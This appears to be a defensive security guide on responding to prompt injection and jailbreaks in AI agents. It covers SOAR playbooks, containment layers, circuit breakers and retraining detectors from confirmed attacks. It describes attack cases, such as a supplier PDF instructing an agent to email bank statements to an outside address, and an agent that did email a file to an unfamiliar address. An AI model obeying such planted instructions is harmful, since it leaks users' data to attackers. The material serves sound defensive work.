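The assistant is safest if it never receives the text. It can do much of the sorting with scores, times, identifiers, hashes and counts. Attackers can also choose email subjects, file names and some tool arguments, and a judge's written explanation may quote the attack. The application should therefore remove the excerpt and replace these other fields with identifiers before it passes the record to the assistant.

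If a model has to read the text, it should be a separate model with no tools and no access to other data. Hostile text could still make it choose the wrong answer, even if the application accepts only fixed answers such as "attack", "harmless" or "unsure", so the model's answer alone shouldn't be enough to close a case. Analysts who read the text should have a viewer that reveals invisible characters and disables links.

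Splunk warns that a model used to judge injections may refuse the request because its own safety filter blocks the attack text, and suggests using a filter that doesn't block jailbreaks. Isolating the model would then be more important, because it would read the most hostile text with less protection than usual.

The company's own detector could also flag the excerpt when the assistant opens it. The SIEM would then receive a new alert with the same excerpt, and the cycle could repeat each time the assistant opened the latest alert. To prevent this, the application should label the text as coming from the security log and add repeat flags to the original case instead of opening new cases.

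## Automating the response with SOAR

After an inline check blocks an attack, someone still has to deal with the account or document it came from and any other sessions exposed to it. An analyst doing this by hand has to notice the alert and then log in to several systems. A SOAR system connects to those systems and can start responding within seconds of the SIEM opening an incident.

Teams can write playbooks in CACAO, a shared format from the standards body OASIS, so that different products can run them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes a sample playbook for prompt injection. The playbook suspends the session if the injection came from the user's input, filters or rescores the document if it came from a retrieved document, and disables the agent if it came from the agent's configuration. In every case, it then alerts the security team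 and logs the incident.

The sample has no step for finding other sessions that read the same document. It also uses a "decision" step, which isn't among the CACAO step types the framework lists, so a team would probably have to rewrite it before any software could run it.

### Repeated jailbreak attempts by one account

Suppose Priya's account sends a dozen different jailbreak prompts at three in the morning. The detector blocks them all, and the SIEM opens an incident. A playbook could then run these steps, with limits that each company would set for itself:

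1. Enrich the case. The SOAR system collects the account's recent logins and devices, its owner's job, and any flagged prompts that got through. If the account belongs to an authorised tester who has a test scheduled, the playbook records the attempts and stops.
2. Limit the account to ten requests an hour for a day. This slows down someone who is refining an attack, while an employee writing a course on phishing can keep working.
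3. Require fresh authentication. The system ends every open session on the account and asks for a new login with a physical security key. A thief who has only Priya's password or a stolen session can't get back in.
4. Send the case to an analyst, who reads the prompts and the login history within four working hours. If the prompts were harmless, the analyst lifts the limit and saves them as hard negatives.
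5. Suspend the account if the analyst finds deliberate misuse or a theft that Priya hasn't yet resolved. The notice explains how to appeal.

Passing the third step shows that someone with Priya's key is present, but the review still goes ahead because Priya may have written the prompts herself. Fresh authentication is much less informative on a public chat service, where the attacker often owns the account.

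*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes Google's plans for a similar approach to controlling access. It distinguishes challenges, such as touching a security key or explaining why a file is needed, from containments, which take away some or all of a user's access. Passing a challenge can relax some containments, but others stay in place until the security team has spoken to the user and perhaps the user's manager.

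### An injected document

Now suppose a colleague saves a supplier's PDF in a shared folder, and it contains an instruction to send bank statements to an outside address. Priya's agent reads the PDF and proposes the email, and the inline check blocks it. The second playbook has six steps:

1. Pause the agent's session and save a copy of its context, notes and pending actions.
2. Revoke the session's access tokens, the temporary credentials that let the agent use Priya's mailbox and files.
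3. Quarantine the PDF, along with any identical copies, its entry in the search index, and any notes the agent saved from it.
4. Search the logs for every session that has read the PDF since it arrived. Include sessions that read a note or summary written by one of the exposed agents. Disable sending and payment tools in any that are still running.
5. List what each agent did after reading the PDF, and compare those actions with its user's request.
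6. Restore access by starting a new session with new tokens and without the PDF.

The fourth step matters because the detector may have missed the PDF in earlier sessions. The step works only if the logs record which documents each session retrieved, a field the Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging.

Suppose the search finds 12 sessions. In eight, the agent only wrote a summary, and in three its actions matched the user's request. In the last, it emailed a file to an unfamiliar address. The playbook can restore the first eight automatically, but should warn their users that the summaries may be unreliable. A person should check the other four. For agent investigations, Microsoft's playbook also covers what data each agent had permission to access and whether it used that permission as expected.

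AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends saving the agent's state before revoking its credentials, then notifying any automated processes that depend on the agent. AWS warns against stopping an agent without revoking its credentials, because someone could restart it with the same permissions. It also suggests requiring more than one person to approve before a quarantined agent is restored. That makes sense for an agent that pays suppliers, but would be excessive for one that only writes summaries.

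Pausing an agent can also cause damage. Saul (2025), who manages AWS's incident response team for customers, warns in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that containment sometimes does more harm than the attacker. Saul's example is killing an agent and corrupting the systems that rely on its work. If a playbook paused an agent after 25 of 40 supplier payments, a careless restart could pay those 25 suppliers again. The saved state should therefore record which payments went through.

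### Containment on four layers at once

Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute and three AWS specialists published guidance on securing agents in 2026. According to Help Net Security, they recommend containing a compromised agent on four layers at once:

- Identity: revoke its credentials and suspend its sessions.
- Network: block its outgoing connections.
- Tools: disable its tools and freeze its state.
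- Data: restrict what it can read and log more of its activity.

If one layer fails, another can still limit the damage. For example, some services accept a token until it expires, even after the company has revoked it, but blocking the connection can still stop data from leaving. Acting on all four layers at once could conflict with AWS's advice to save the agent's state first. Pausing the agent resolves most of the conflict, because it can do no harm during the few seconds it takes to save a copy. If the copy fails, the playbook should continue without it.

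The guidance also recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. The reasoning is that an agent shown a warning won't stop to reconsider as a person might.

However, a circuit breaker based on behaviour needs a sensible threshold. While a team collects the recommended 30 days of baseline data, its riskiest agents run with untuned rules. A threshold set by guesswork during that time could repeatedly stop normal work or miss an attack.

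Refusing every tool call that a policy doesn't permit needs no baseline, but attackers can still abuse the permitted calls. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor, said a list of approved commands had made some attacks easier because the agent already had permission to run the commands they needed. For the first month, a team could add fixed limits, such as ten external emails an hour and none to a new address without approval.

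### What may run unattended

A simple rule is to let software take reversible steps at moderate confidence, but require a person to approve any irreversible step, however high the confidence. A step is reversible only if someone can undo its consequences. An administrator can reactivate an employee's account in seconds, but she may already have missed a deadline while locked out.

| Step | Can someone undo it? | Who decides |
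|---|---|---|
| Save evidence, add context to the case | Nothing to undo | Software, for every flag |
| Limit requests, quarantine a document, disable sending tools | Yes, with a short delay | Software, at moderate confidence |
| Pause an agent and revoke its session's tokens | Usually, if its work can wait | Software, at higher confidence |
| Suspend a person's account | Only partly | A person |
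| Delete a document, wipe an agent's memory, report someone to the police | No | A person |

The guidance by Rittenhouse and Johnson is slightly stricter about confidence. It allows low-impact actions to run unattended when confidence is high, and sends high-impact ones to a person regardless of the confidence score. But enrichment may never produce high confidence, so waiting for it would often leave a hostile document in circulation.

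In an invented example, a company's detector flags 1,000 documents over several months, and 100 of them contain real attacks. For each flagged document, the SOAR system checks whether the sender is new to the company and whether an agent that read the document proposed an action nobody had requested.

| Flags | Attacks | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| From a new sender | 80 | 180 | 31% |
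| From a new sender, followed by an unrequested action | 40 | 4 | 91% |

Suppose wrongly quarantining a document costs $20 in delay, and leaving a hostile one in place costs $100 on average. Quarantine is then worthwhile, by the same cost rule as for blocking, when the probability of an attack is above 20 / 120, or about 17%. The playbook should therefore quarantine the 260 documents from new senders, but not all 1,000. Permanently deleting a document that the company needs might cost $2,000, which raises the threshold to about 95%, above the probability for even the last group.

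One drawback of enrichment is that this playbook would leave twenty attacks for an analyst because they came from familiar senders, perhaps through stolen mailboxes. The extra evidence must also be independent of the detector. A second classifier that reads the same text may make the same mistake, so its agreement would add little evidence.

Someone also has to decide in advance who can approve stopping a system. Saul recommends a decision tree for each AI component that lists the ways to contain it, how each would harm the business and who can approve it. AWS also advises planning how critical work will continue while agents are offline.

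Some companies let a language model choose the response. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) proposes using separate software to limit such a model to a fixed set of actions. An attacker who plants instructions in the logs could then trigger only those actions, but could still cause trouble if they include suspending accounts.

### When an attacker turns the automation on users

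An attacker who can trigger a damaging false alarm may not need to fool the agent. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrated attacks that exploit false positives to block legitimate users' requests. Automation can make this worse, because a single flag may affect an account or a whole department.

Suppose someone emails the same suspicious text to 300 employees, and their agents all open it. A playbook that suspended every affected account would let the attacker shut out 300 people with one email. A better playbook quarantines the email and disables risky tools only in the sessions that read it. Three precautions reduce the danger further:

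- Act against whoever supplied the text, and don't count the flag towards suspending the user whose agent opened it.
- Limit how much the automation can do before a person looks. For example, after pausing 20 sessions in an hour, it could continue with document quarantines and tool restrictions but call an analyst before pausing any more.
- Make automatic restrictions expire after a few hours unless someone renews them.

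The limit creates a risk in a real mass attack, when many sessions need containing quickly, so the milder steps should continue after the automation reaches the limit.

### When the agent has already acted

Containment can also come too late. An agent that makes one tool call every two seconds makes 90 calls in three minutes. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* points out that an agent with access to a database and the internet could read a table and send it out before a control tuned for people has finished sampling. Cloudflare sells network controls, but the arithmetic supports its conclusion that preventive checks have to run inline.

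SOAR can't replace those checks, but a short delay can give it time to stop an action. If the mail system holds an agent's external emails for five minutes, a playbook that finishes in three can still cancel them. The company can delay only emails to new recipients, so that most emails go out immediately.

If Priya's bank statements have already leaked, disabling her agent won't recover them. The playbook needs a separate branch that alerts the bank, replaces any exposed passwords and keys, and preserves the evidence. It should also bring in the company's lawyers, because privacy laws may set a deadline for reporting the leak. Recovery is less well developed than detection. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, lists cleaning poisoned memory, replacing credentials, reconstructing events and notifying others affected among directions for future work.

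### Feeding confirmed cases back to the detector

Once an analyst has confirmed an attack, the team can use it to improve the detector. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a detector could learn from as few as one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each strategy, aimed at different harmful requests.

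The best of five methods retrained Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, on these imitations and on harmless prompts. It cut the success rate of the original strategies by 99.6% and that of unfamiliar variants by 93.6%, averaged over three guarded models. Automatically written text patterns worked nearly as well on the original strategies but much less well on the variants. Generating more imitations also helped considerably.

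Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. But those prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that also supplied the harmless training examples, so refusals might rise more for other users. The method also assumes that someone notices successful jailbreaks afterwards, because the detector learns from them.

Later work tries to automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) identifies prompts unlike those in its training data, then updates only a small part of the model so that it doesn't forget earlier attacks. By 2026, the security vendor Sangfor had put a more complete system into production. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how it works:

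1. Security staff confirm a new kind of jailbreak or harmful request and supply at least 30 examples.
2. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, 20% to 30% of the harmless ones closely resemble attacks. For a new harmful subject, all of them do.
3. Other software checks the labels and selects more of the examples that the current detector gets wrong. If it blocks too much, for instance, training concentrates on harmless prompts.
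4. The system retrains the detector, tests it and either releases it or generates more data.

Sangfor reports that an update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. The system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months without a person taking over. It can also search live traffic for unfamiliar subjects, but it alerts staff only when at least 30 similar conversations appear. A single hostile PDF sent to one company wouldn't trigger an alert, so this method doesn't replace the analysts' case reviews.

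A quick update can also add false alarms, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did when it flagged routine coding requests. Before releasing an update, a team should run regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken what used to work. *SoK* (2026), another review of attacks on agents, recommends turning each incident into such a test.

The tests should cover old attacks, new variants that the team kept out of training, and a large set of harmless traffic. Suppose the old detector flags 10 of 10,000 harmless requests and the new one flags 25. On a service with 100,000 requests a day, the update would block about 150 more harmless requests daily, so the team should fix the new detector or raise its threshold before release. The team should train only on cases that a person has confirmed. Otherwise an attacker could flood the system with mislabelled examples, and the detector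 would learn from them.

### Measuring the response

Time to contain should run from when the first agent reads the hostile text until the last exposed session loses its risky tools. Suppose an agent reads a hostile file at 09:02, a detector flags the file in another session at 09:14, and the playbook finishes at 09:17. Counting from the alert gives three minutes, but the agents were exposed for 15. The guidance by Rittenhouse and Johnson has a similar measure, "attack surface minutes", for how long a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. A team should report the slowest cases as well as the median, along with the number of tool calls that went through before containment.

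The share of automatic actions that people later reverse measures false alarms, provided someone reviews the actions. In the quarantine example, 180 of the 260 documents were harmless, so analysts should eventually release about 69% of them. If they released only 10%, they would probably be leaving harmless documents in quarantine. A high share may be acceptable for a step that causes little disruption, such as quarantine, but would be alarming for pausing agents, so the team should track the share separately for each kind of action.

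Repeat incidents show whether the playbook dealt with the source. If a team isolates 40 hostile accounts or documents and six of them cause another incident within 30 days, the repeat rate is 15%. The playbook may have missed copies of a document or restored an account before its owner changed a stolen password. A low rate is weaker evidence of success than a high rate is of failure, because an attacker can return with a new address and be counted as a new source.

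Real incidents may be too rare to measure how well a response playbook works. AWS recommends testing containment every quarter. A team can plant a harmless marked document in a test copy of its system, let several agents read it, and time how long the playbook takes to find every agent that read it.
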